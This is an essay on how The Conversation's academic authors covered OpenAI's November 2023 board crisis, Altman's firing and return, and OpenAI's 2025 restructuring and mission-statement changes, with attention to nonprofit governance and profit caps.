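# The Conversation's coverage of frontier AI labs, including the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

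## The Conversation, OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

The Conversation is a nonprofit news site whose articles academics write and journalists edit. It covers the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On a Friday in November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he was reinstated and most of the board had left. Academics wrote about the crisis for the site as it happened, and they have kept writing about the labs since. Much of the argument concerns self-governance, meaning a company's own arrangements for keeping its conduct safe and true to its mission, as opposed to outside regulation.

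### How the site works

Andrew Jaspan launched The Conversation in Australia in 2011. Australian journalists openly mocked it, including Jonathan Este (2025), who now edits international affairs for the UK edition. He counts ten editions across 14 countries. Each edition has its own editor and staff, and all follow common rules.

The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) require authors to work for an accredited university or research body, or to have a formal connection to one. Authors are normally at least PhD candidates, or have a teaching post or an active research profile. Except in "exceptional circumstances", they may write only about subjects on which they have significant research expertise. In practice this keeps out most campaigners and company staff, including the labs' own researchers unless they also hold an academic post.

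Academics can pitch ideas to The Conversation, or an editor can approach them when a story breaks. An article may take one side of a controversy, provided the author does not leave out inconvenient relevant facts. Each edition's editor is responsible for balance, which is supposed to come from the articles published over time. The lead author approves the finished piece, including the headline and captions, and the editor decides whether to publish it. An academic who comments on facts already on the public record usually does not have to ask the company concerned for a response, though the obligation grows with the seriousness of the criticism. The editors also generally turn down articles that merely rebut an earlier one, so authors who disagree about OpenAI have to make a fresh case each time, and readers have to compare the articles themselves.

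Authors must also declare any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject, or that a reader might think bears on it. This includes research grants, political affiliations and shares, so a professor who owned Microsoft stock would have to disclose it when writing about OpenAI. The site prints the disclosure statement alongside the article. Its purpose is mostly to inform readers, not to block the author, but an editor who finds a conflict too serious should look for someone else. An author who conceals a conflict may lose the chance to write for the site again.

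Universities, research bodies, foundations, governments, companies and individual donors fund The Conversation, which carries almost no advertising. In a note on its page for the site's *5 essential reads on the new era of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), the University of Colorado Boulder acknowledges that it helps fund the US edition. Funders have to accept that the editors control the content. Universities are still paying for a site that publishes their own staff, which gives them an interest in showing academics to advantage. It is harder to see why that would make anyone gentle with AI companies, although corporate sponsors also fund the site.

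Most people who read The Conversation's articles read them somewhere other than its own site. Its *Republishing guidelines* put everything under a Creative Commons Attribution/No derivatives licence, so anyone may reprint an article for free, even on a page with advertisements, if they credit the author, the author's institution and the site. They may adjust it for time, place and house style, but any other change, including translation, needs the author's approval. Online copies must contain an invisible one-pixel image that lets the site and its authors see where an article has been republished. *Does engagement predict research use?* (Zardo, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) gave the monthly readership as about 3.8 million on the site and a further 35 million through republication, or about nine readers in ten.

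The wording of a date changed between reprints of an article on Altman by Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. The Conversation published the article after OpenAI's board had picked Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. It probably appeared within the next few hours, because it did not mention that Microsoft was hiring Altman, which the company announced late the same night in California. A Canadian employment-law site reprinted the article as *Who is Sam Altman, OpenAI’s wunderkind ex-CEO* and kept Walsh's statement that discussions about Altman's return "began today". In the version that a Namibian news site ran as *OpenAI*, "today" had become "on Monday". That was the correct day in Sydney, but it was a day late in San Francisco, where the discussions took place over the weekend.

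The business school at Walsh's university, UNSW, put Walsh's piece on its website as *Who is OpenAI’s Sam Altman* after Altman had returned. It updated the first sentence to say that the board had fired "(and just rehired)" him but left the rest unchanged. A few lines further down, the article still reports that the attempt to rehire Altman had failed.

All four versions contain the same two mistakes. Walsh called co-founder Greg Brockman the chief technology officer, but Mira Murati held that post. He also wrote that OpenAI capped returns for its investors, including Microsoft, at 100 times their stake, but that cap applied only to the earliest investors. The Conversation promises to tell republishers about corrections, but it can do so only after someone notices an error. The three republished copies also lack a disclosure statement, which the republishing terms do not require. This safeguard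 appears only on the original page, which a minority of the article's readers see.

The format is still useful because editors often need a story within a few hours, as Este describes. While the sacking was still news, Walsh's article explained why a nonprofit board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. But the article is about a thousand words long, which is typical (the UK edition also publishes long reads of 3,000 to 4,000), and that leaves little room for the exceptions in a complicated contract. Walsh also had no inside access, and relied on Bloomberg, The Information, unnamed "inside reports" and "the word on the street" for what had happened in private. His expertise was in AI, while the dispute was mostly about the powers of a board. The Conversation has now published enough articles of this kind that Toronto Metropolitan University's *Frames of AI & Robotics in Explanatory Journalism*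 used its English-language editions to study how the COVID-19 pandemic changed media portrayals of AI.

### OpenAI before the crisis

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The founders said they would pursue it "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but money became a constraint anyway. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reported that, even with $1 billion from wealthy backers, OpenAI could not keep pace with labs inside the big cloud-computing companies, because those labs did not pay market rates for servers. OpenAI also spent heavily on salaries, paying its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor,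 reduced his commitment and left the board in February 2018.

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could raise money from investors (OpenAI, 2019). This is a case of hybrid governance, which joins an organisation with a social mission to a business that needs capital. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose first legal duty was to advance the aims of OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

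By 2023 the structure had more layers. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a for-profit company, which controlled the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company owned by employees and investors held most of the operating business, and Microsoft held a minority share. Investors and employees thus held most of the economic value, but the nonprofit's board had the power to hire and fire the chief executive.

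The 2019 arrangement, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company, also limited what investors could earn. Each investor could receive at most an agreed multiple of the sum they invested, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for first-round investors, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. It negotiated the multiple separately with each later investor and expected it to fall as the company made progress and the risk shrank. Microsoft was not in the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

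A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects details that emerged later. In 2021 Altman put the cap in "single digits", apparently for new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. If that increase compounds, a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten, which makes it a fairly weak limit. The post concludes that OpenAI was less a capped-profit company than one that tended to negotiate caps, and that seems right.

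The argument that the cap protected the public depends a good deal on the size of the multiple. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Microsoft had pledged $13 billion by November 2023. If the full amount was capped at 100 times, Microsoft could have collected $1.3 trillion before any excess went to the nonprofit, compared with $117 billion at nine times.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion, some of which was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for its Azure cloud service. In exchange, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft held a significant minority stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. By November 2023, Microsoft had invested many billions of dollars but still had no seat, and Walsh reported that it learned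 of Altman's firing only moments before the public did.

Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, resigned earlier in 2023, leaving a board of six. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman, who chaired the board, and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of these outside directors held equity in OpenAI. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. With six directors instead of nine, removing Altman took four votes rather than five, and Sutskever and the three outside directors made up those four. The 2023 articles discuss this structure, which lasted until OpenAI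 reorganised in October 2025.

### From firing to return

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors removed Altman, who learned of it on a video call minutes beforehand. In a public statement, the board said it had removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and was supposed to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. On Saturday, under pressure from investors, the directors agreed in principle to step down and let Altman return, but they missed the deadline. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead chose Shear, a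 former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also publicly apologised for his part in the firing. The board still had the same legal authority as on Friday, but it could not make anyone stay. The two sides reached a deal on the evening of Tuesday 21 November, and OpenAI announced it early on Wednesday 22 November, New York time. Altman returned as chief executive. As Gordon reported, a new initial board took over, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The other members were the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the six previous directors to keep his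 seat. As part of the compromise, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct.

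## What academics wrote about Altman's firing and return

Five academics wrote about the crisis for The Conversation in November and December 2023, when the only official reason for the firing was that Altman had not been candid with the board. Better evidence emerged in 2024 and 2026, and some of their arguments fit it much better than others.

### The split over speed and the "genius founder"

Walsh wrote first and attributed the firing to a disagreement over how quickly to develop AI. According to the reports he relied on, Sutskever thought that the company was moving too fast and that Altman cared more about money than safety, and Sutskever persuaded the three outside directors to act. Walsh also saw a wider problem, which was that AGI costs billions to develop and pursuing that money may pull a company away from the public good. Altman had recently pitched investors several new projects,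 including custom chips that would compete with Nvidia's.

Walsh expected OpenAI to struggle to raise money, and thought a funding round at a valuation of about $90 billion might fall through. He was wrong. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, more than nine times as much. But Walsh was writing in the short period when Altman seemed to have gone for good, and the firing did frighten investors. City Journal quotes Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, who wrote that they "were just not going to fund a company that could self-destruct" so easily. From 2024, some of them would invest only if OpenAI changed its structure.

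He was right that Sutskever might leave or be pushed out. Sutskever lost his board seat when Altman returned, and Altman would say only that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever was still at OpenAI in March 2024, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), but left two months later.

Walsh also suggested that the firing might have dealt with Sutskever's worry about speed, but that now looks doubtful. Jan Leike, Sutskever's co-leader on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

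Joanne Gray, who lectures in digital cultures at the University of Sydney, argued in *Should OpenAI's board have fired Sam Altman?* (2023) that it was good that the board had the power to fire Altman, but left open whether it was right to do so. She wrote that Silicon Valley celebrates people such as Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg as innate geniuses and overlooks their privilege, hard work and luck. This story makes a start-up easier to sell and justifies putting the founder at the top and keeping him there.

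Gray's example is Google, which created three classes of share when it restructured as Alphabet: one with ordinary votes, one with ten times the votes for the founders, and one with no votes, mainly for employees. This let Larry Page and Sergey Brin keep control of a public company. Altman had no such protection, because he held no equity in OpenAI's operating business and the other directors on its board could outvote him. Gray thought more companies should be built like OpenAI, and listed founders who had betrayed the people who trusted them, including Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. These cases show how much damage an unchecked founder can do, but OpenAI's board had not accused Altman of anything comparable.

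Gray wrote when Altman appeared to be going to Microsoft, but he was back at OpenAI almost at once, which undercut part of her argument. The board had the legal power she praised, but it could not make its decision last. It is also unclear whom such a board answers to. City Journal objects that the directors served "humanity", which meant "no one in particular", and so followed only their own moral hunches. Gray partly concedes this when she ends by calling for more public oversight, because the public had no say in who sat on OpenAI's board.

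### The three duties of a nonprofit director

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, gave the most systematic account of the five, in an article that also appears on Tufts's Digital Planet site. He described OpenAI as a case of hybrid governance and compared it with the Philadelphia Inquirer, owned by a nonprofit institute; Patagonia, a clothing company owned by a nonprofit trust; and BRAC, a development organisation founded in Bangladesh that controls several businesses that benefit the poor. OpenAI's model is therefore less unusual than it looked in November 2023, but none of these other organisations had to raise $13 billion from investors who expected a return.

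The main job of a hybrid organisation's board is to prevent mission drift, in which commercial aims gradually displace social purpose. Ebrahim assessed OpenAI's directors against the three duties of nonprofit board members.

The duty of obedience requires directors to serve the mission, and Ebrahim thought they were trying to do this when they fired Altman. The board's statement mentioned only candour, and Ebrahim did not explain the connection, which is that directors cannot know whether the company is serving its mission if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them. He pointed to signs of an older dispute about safety. Dario Amodei, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, had tried to persuade the board to remove Altman before leaving to found Anthropic. Ebrahim dated this to 2021, "just after" Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, but Microsoft made that investment in July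 2019.

His other sign was a paper that Toner had co-written a month before the firing. According to Ebrahim, it criticised OpenAI's "frantic corner-cutting" around the release of ChatGPT. This misreads the paper. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), published by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that are credible because the sender will lose something by failing to follow through. One example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar, which the paper describes as avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

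The companies cutting corners were mainly OpenAI's competitors. Google, for instance, set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Toner and her co-authors did criticise OpenAI, but on different grounds. They wrote that ChatGPT's release had encouraged a race among competitors and had overshadowed the safety document that OpenAI later published with its GPT-4 model.

The duty of care requires directors to make decisions diligently. Ebrahim applied it to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and thought the board could reasonably ask whether the product had sufficient guardrails. He had seen students use ChatGPT to cheat, and he feared much worse, such as help designing pathogens. However, Toner later said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. If so, it had no chance to ask about guardrails before the release.

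Ebrahim did not apply the duty of care to the firing itself, where the directors look weakest. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the main people affected, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They also did not expect the firing to destabilise the company. Gray had written that the decision rested on an internal investigation, as the board itself suggested at the time, but the directors' actions beforehand fell well short of what that phrase implies.

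The duty of loyalty requires directors to avoid or deal with conflicts of interest. Three of the six directors were paid executives of the company they were supposed to oversee, which the nonprofit world regards as a conflict. Ebrahim was not surprised that all three independent directors voted to fire Altman and that all three paid executives "ultimately backed him".

That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the three executives was Altman himself and another, Sutskever, had supplied the fourth vote that the independent directors needed. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Sutskever, testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He may have been sincere, but saving the company could also have served his interest as an employee, so the conflict that Ebrahim identified was real even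 if it did not decide the outcome.

Ebrahim also wrote that Microsoft "owns 49%" of the for-profit subsidiary. Many news reports used this figure, but it described a share of profits, and Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI. In January 2023 Fortune, whose reporters had seen documents about the deal, compared it to OpenAI lending itself to Microsoft until it had repaid Microsoft's capital "and then some". The error makes Microsoft look more like a normal shareholder than it was. Ebrahim's main point still holds, because a large claim on future profits gives an investor a strong interest in how fast OpenAI sells its products.

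Ebrahim did not think a better board would be enough. Even if the new directors put the mission ahead of profit, large for-profit corporations such as Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet would still dominate the industry, so he wanted "regulation with teeth".

### Regulators, public money or a better board

In an article for The Conversation that the South African site Stuff reprinted, a lecturer in artificial intelligence at King's College London asked whether AI developers can regulate themselves, and whether the public can trust a company to do so if its senior staff hold very different views on how to develop AI. Most of the article concerns the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can leak private information, follow malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in a prompt, or absorb prejudices from their training data. News reports in 2018, for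 example, said that Amazon had scrapped a hiring algorithm because it penalised women, seemingly after training on data mostly from male candidates.

The lecturer also wrote that outside regulation is difficult, because a model can go from research to use so quickly that regulators have little time to anticipate the risks, and few regulators have the skills or computing power to examine one. Overseeing early research and training may therefore be more effective. Regulators would also need a benchmark for when a system is "safe enough", with stricter requirements in areas such as criminal justice and hiring. The lecturer did not propose one or say who should set it, beyond hoping that developers, regulators and a diverse sample of the public would work together. That would leave the companies with a large say over their own standard.

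Peter Bloom, a professor of management at the University of Essex, blamed the trouble on who pays for AI. He wrote in The Conversation that Altman's firing and return gave a glimpse of how much a few corporations and individuals control the technology. OpenAI had given up its purely nonprofit form because it could not match the salaries and stock options at Google and Facebook. Bloom proposed stronger regulators, "democratic ownership models" and public investment, especially in areas that companies neglect, such as safety and transparency. He did not say how much the state should spend or how democratic ownership would work at a company that trains AI systems.

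Bloom wrote that OpenAI's profits were capped at "1,000 times any annual investment". The actual cap for the first investors was 100 times their total investment. The correct figure would have supported his argument nearly as well, because a hundredfold return is still a large profit.

Their disagreement is over why the board lost. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, counts the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic among the most ambitious attempts to let directors weigh interests other than those of shareholders. If OpenAI's version failed because three directors were insiders and the other three handled the firing badly, then Gray's remedy, more companies with boards like this, could work with better boards. But the insiders did not stop the vote to fire Altman. The board lost afterwards, when almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave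 and Microsoft offered them jobs. No rule about who sits on a board would change that. A clearer explanation to the staff might have, though nobody can know how many would have decided not to sign.

Regulation avoids this weakness because a regulator's authority does not depend on a company's engineers staying. This favours Ebrahim's position over Gray's. Public funding would make OpenAI less dependent on investors, but its researchers could still leave for a company that paid more, and Bloom himself named pay as one reason the nonprofit model failed.

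### The case for bringing Altman back

None of the five made the employees' and investors' case at any length. Gray said the staff believed in Altman's vision and disliked how easily the board could dismiss him. She asked whether they were right to be upset but did not answer. Ebrahim treated the rebellion mostly as a conflict between money and the mission.

The employees had a better case than this suggests. The directors had fired Altman without notice and would not give examples of what he had done wrong. If the staff left, the nonprofit would control an empty company, which could hardly build AGI for anyone's benefit. City Journal reports that when someone warned Toner that OpenAI could collapse without Altman, she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." The reply is defensible if a reckless OpenAI would be worse than none. But the board had not publicly accused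 OpenAI of recklessness, so its employees had no reason to accept its collapse.

The employees who signed the petition had mixed motives, since OpenAI's collapse would have wiped out their jobs and the value of their equity. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam acknowledged that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The petition is poor evidence of whether Altman had been honest with the board, because the signers had so much at stake and most of them were in no position to know.

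Investors could argue that four people had put the company they had paid for at risk overnight. Microsoft, the largest investor, had almost no warning. Its chief executive, Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* report that he testified Microsoft wanted clarity from the board and was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire Altman and others if necessary. Musk's lawyer called Microsoft instrumental in Altman's return. The two accounts are compatible, because an open offer of jobs made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave, whatever Nadella intended.

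The need for outside money is hard to dispute. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI closed its defence by playing depositions by Murati and McCauley to show that its leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary. OpenAI could use McCauley's evidence on this point even though she had voted to fire Altman. This does not mean the money had to be private, but any public fund of the kind Bloom wanted would have had to be very large.

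### Why the board fired him

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the firing followed from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. It also wrote that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

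This finding is awkward for Walsh, whose unnamed sources had said speed was the main issue, and for the King's College lecturer, who introduced the subject with reported arguments about safety. But WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, which supported the complaint about candour. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

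OpenAI did not publish the full report. Gerut pointed out that the summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a firing. The lawyers did the review for a committee of the new board, which had replaced the old directors as part of the deal for Altman's return. This is no reason to think the lawyers got it wrong, but outsiders cannot check which incidents they examined.

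The same month, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). On a podcast in May, Toner accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Hetzner reports. She said that after *Decoding Intentions* came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. She denied that a technological advance had frightened the directors into acting.

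Toner and McCauley, who had sat on the board Ebrahim wrote about, took a view close to his in The Economist, concluding that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. But Toner's complaint was that the board could not believe what Altman told it, and she had not claimed that it fired him over a dangerous product. The board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and a board that poorly informed cannot do much about safety either. The WilmerHale review's distinction between trust and safety fairly describes what prompted the vote, but it matters less for a board whose whole purpose was to keep the technology safe.

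The trial in May 2026 added sworn testimony from more people. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, Ortutay and O'Brien report. He had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

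Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News. The witnesses against him had fallen out with him or left the company, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in using their testimony. But Murati had tried to rehire Altman in 2023 and Sutskever had signed the letter for his return, so neither was simply repeating an old position. Their accounts also agree with the one reason the board gave on the day he was fired.

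## OpenAI's restructuring, mission statement and court case, 2024 to 2026

The board could fire Altman because the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. By autumn 2024, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI planned to end that control. Most of The Conversation's authors on the subject were now specialists in nonprofit or company law, and they asked what obligations OpenAI still had to the public and who could enforce them.

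### The price of leaving the nonprofit

Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024), three law professors who specialise in nonprofits, argued in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* that OpenAI could not have a "quickie divorce" from its charitable obligations. A charity must devote its assets to its legal purposes, and OpenAI's founding certificate gave these as funding AI research and distributing technology that "will benefit the public". Because the nonprofit headed the group, the for-profit business had to serve the same purposes. OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

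By 2024 investors would no longer think of it that way. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and, according to media reports that Horwitz and her co-authors relied on, would have to return the money unless it became a for-profit company within two years. Investors also wanted the caps on their returns removed. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, later approved $22.5 billion on a similar condition, that OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

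Converting a nonprofit often takes little more than a board vote and some forms. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, can insist that the nonprofit get fair value for what it gives up. Horwitz and colleagues divided that value into the nonprofit's share of the business, its control of the whole enterprise and its right to future profits. Investment bankers typically value control at 20% to 40% of a company's worth. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion at the time, so control alone might have been worth $31 billion to $63 billion.

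They thought the right to future profits would be the hardest part to value. If investors had put in $10 billion and could collect 100 times that amount, OpenAI would have to make $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. Like Walsh in 2023, they mistakenly applied the first-round investors' cap to all investors, and the mistake matters more here. With a cap of nine times, the nonprofit would start collecting after $90 billion, so the article probably made its claim look more remote than it was.

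Nobody outside OpenAI could properly calculate what the nonprofit was owed. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not say whether the amount was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. A tax filing suggested to Chan Loui that the nonprofit was entitled to at most half of the company's future profits.

The professors' precedent was the conversion of many health insurers and hospitals into for-profit companies in the 1990s. When Blue Cross Blue Shield of California converted, it paid $3.2 billion to set up two health foundations, and critics later complained that investors had done even better. Horwitz and her co-authors expected OpenAI's conversion to be much larger and possibly create the wealthiest foundation in the United States, ahead of the Gates Foundation, which had $75.2 billion. They were right about the scale, since the nonprofit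 received shares worth about $130 billion. They also expected the road to be "long and bumpy", and Delaware's review alone took just over a year. But they were writing about a nonprofit that would lose control and be compensated for it, and OpenAI's nonprofit formally kept control.

### The reorganisation of October 2025

Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees told the two attorneys general that the plan would transfer control of AGI from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused that group of "serious misconceptions".

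By the time it sent that reply, OpenAI had changed its plan. A spokesman told Axios that the nonprofit would now appoint the for-profit company's board and hold a majority of votes however many shares it owned (*OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

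OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the interests of others besides shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the foundation's stake as 26% and Microsoft's as roughly 27%, with current and former employees and other investors holding the remaining 47%.

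The restructuring removed the profit caps. All the owners now hold ordinary stock, which gains value as the company does. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes what the warrant would bring the foundation only as "significant additional equity". Under the old rules, everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, shareholders will now keep most of the gain, after whatever the foundation receives through the warrant. In exchange, the foundation has wealth it can spend now, without waiting for investors to reach their caps.

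The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out Bonta's conditions, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on the board. OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.

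This was much better than OpenAI's first proposal. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it "a substantial improvement", while maintaining that it went against the charitable mission.

### The word "safely"

In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, who had assessed the old board's duties during the 2023 crisis, wrote about OpenAI again. His school at Tufts reprinted the article as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He had read the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025. OpenAI's filing for 2022 had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

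Ebrahim took this as an explicit signal that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety. He noted that the company faced lawsuits alleging wrongful death and psychological manipulation, and that it had reportedly disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He blamed failures of governance on OpenAI's board, which had "apparently abandoned its mission of safety", and on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had let it happen.

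Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote in Fortune that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. Her own list of the filings contradicts this, and it shows six versions of the statement, which means five changes, not six. Ten days earlier, the software developer Simon Willison had compared the texts in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026). He found that OpenAI added "safely" only in its filing for 2022, kept it for 2023 and deleted it for 2024, so the word can hardly have been the founding promise.

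But Willison's comparison also supports part of Ebrahim's case. In 2016 OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", and from 2021 it aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself. The filing for 2024 was the first that didn't mention safety. The phrase about financial return had also been there from the start, but its removal is easier to interpret, because OpenAI was by then raising billions of dollars from investors who expected a return.

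It is less clear that the mission itself changed. The *Open Letter* of April 2025 quotes OpenAI's legal purpose from its articles of incorporation, and the wording is the same as in the tax filing that Ebrahim read in November. The campaigners were relying on that sentence to oppose the restructuring seven months before the filing came out, so OpenAI may have just copied its legal purpose onto the form. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so the regulator does not seem to have let OpenAI drop safety.

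Neither OpenAI nor Bonta replied to Ebrahim directly, and the statements he and Gioino quote were already public. OpenAI had said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" and that it still planned to pursue its mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI. Its website also says that the mission requires advances in safety. When he announced the agreement, Bonta said that his office had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, and that "safety will be prioritized".

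Ebrahim argued that if the mission does not mention safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it. The memorandum weakens this objection by requiring OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to include the rule about safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". This matters more for accountability than the mission statement's wording, because a decision to release a product early, for instance, could be a safety matter or an ordinary commercial one.

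### Owning shares and choosing directors

Ebrahim also wrote that, with a 26% stake, the nonprofit's board had "given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company", and Gioino repeated the point. This confuses ownership with control. A company can issue some shares that entitle holders to part of its value and others that carry the right to choose its directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept control of Alphabet with special voting shares, as Gray had explained in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. If OpenAI issues new ordinary shares, the foundation's 26% stake will shrink, but it will keep its right to choose the board. Without such rights, the nonprofit would have been exposed to the dilution that Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves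 many unanswered questions* had warned about while the terms were still vague.

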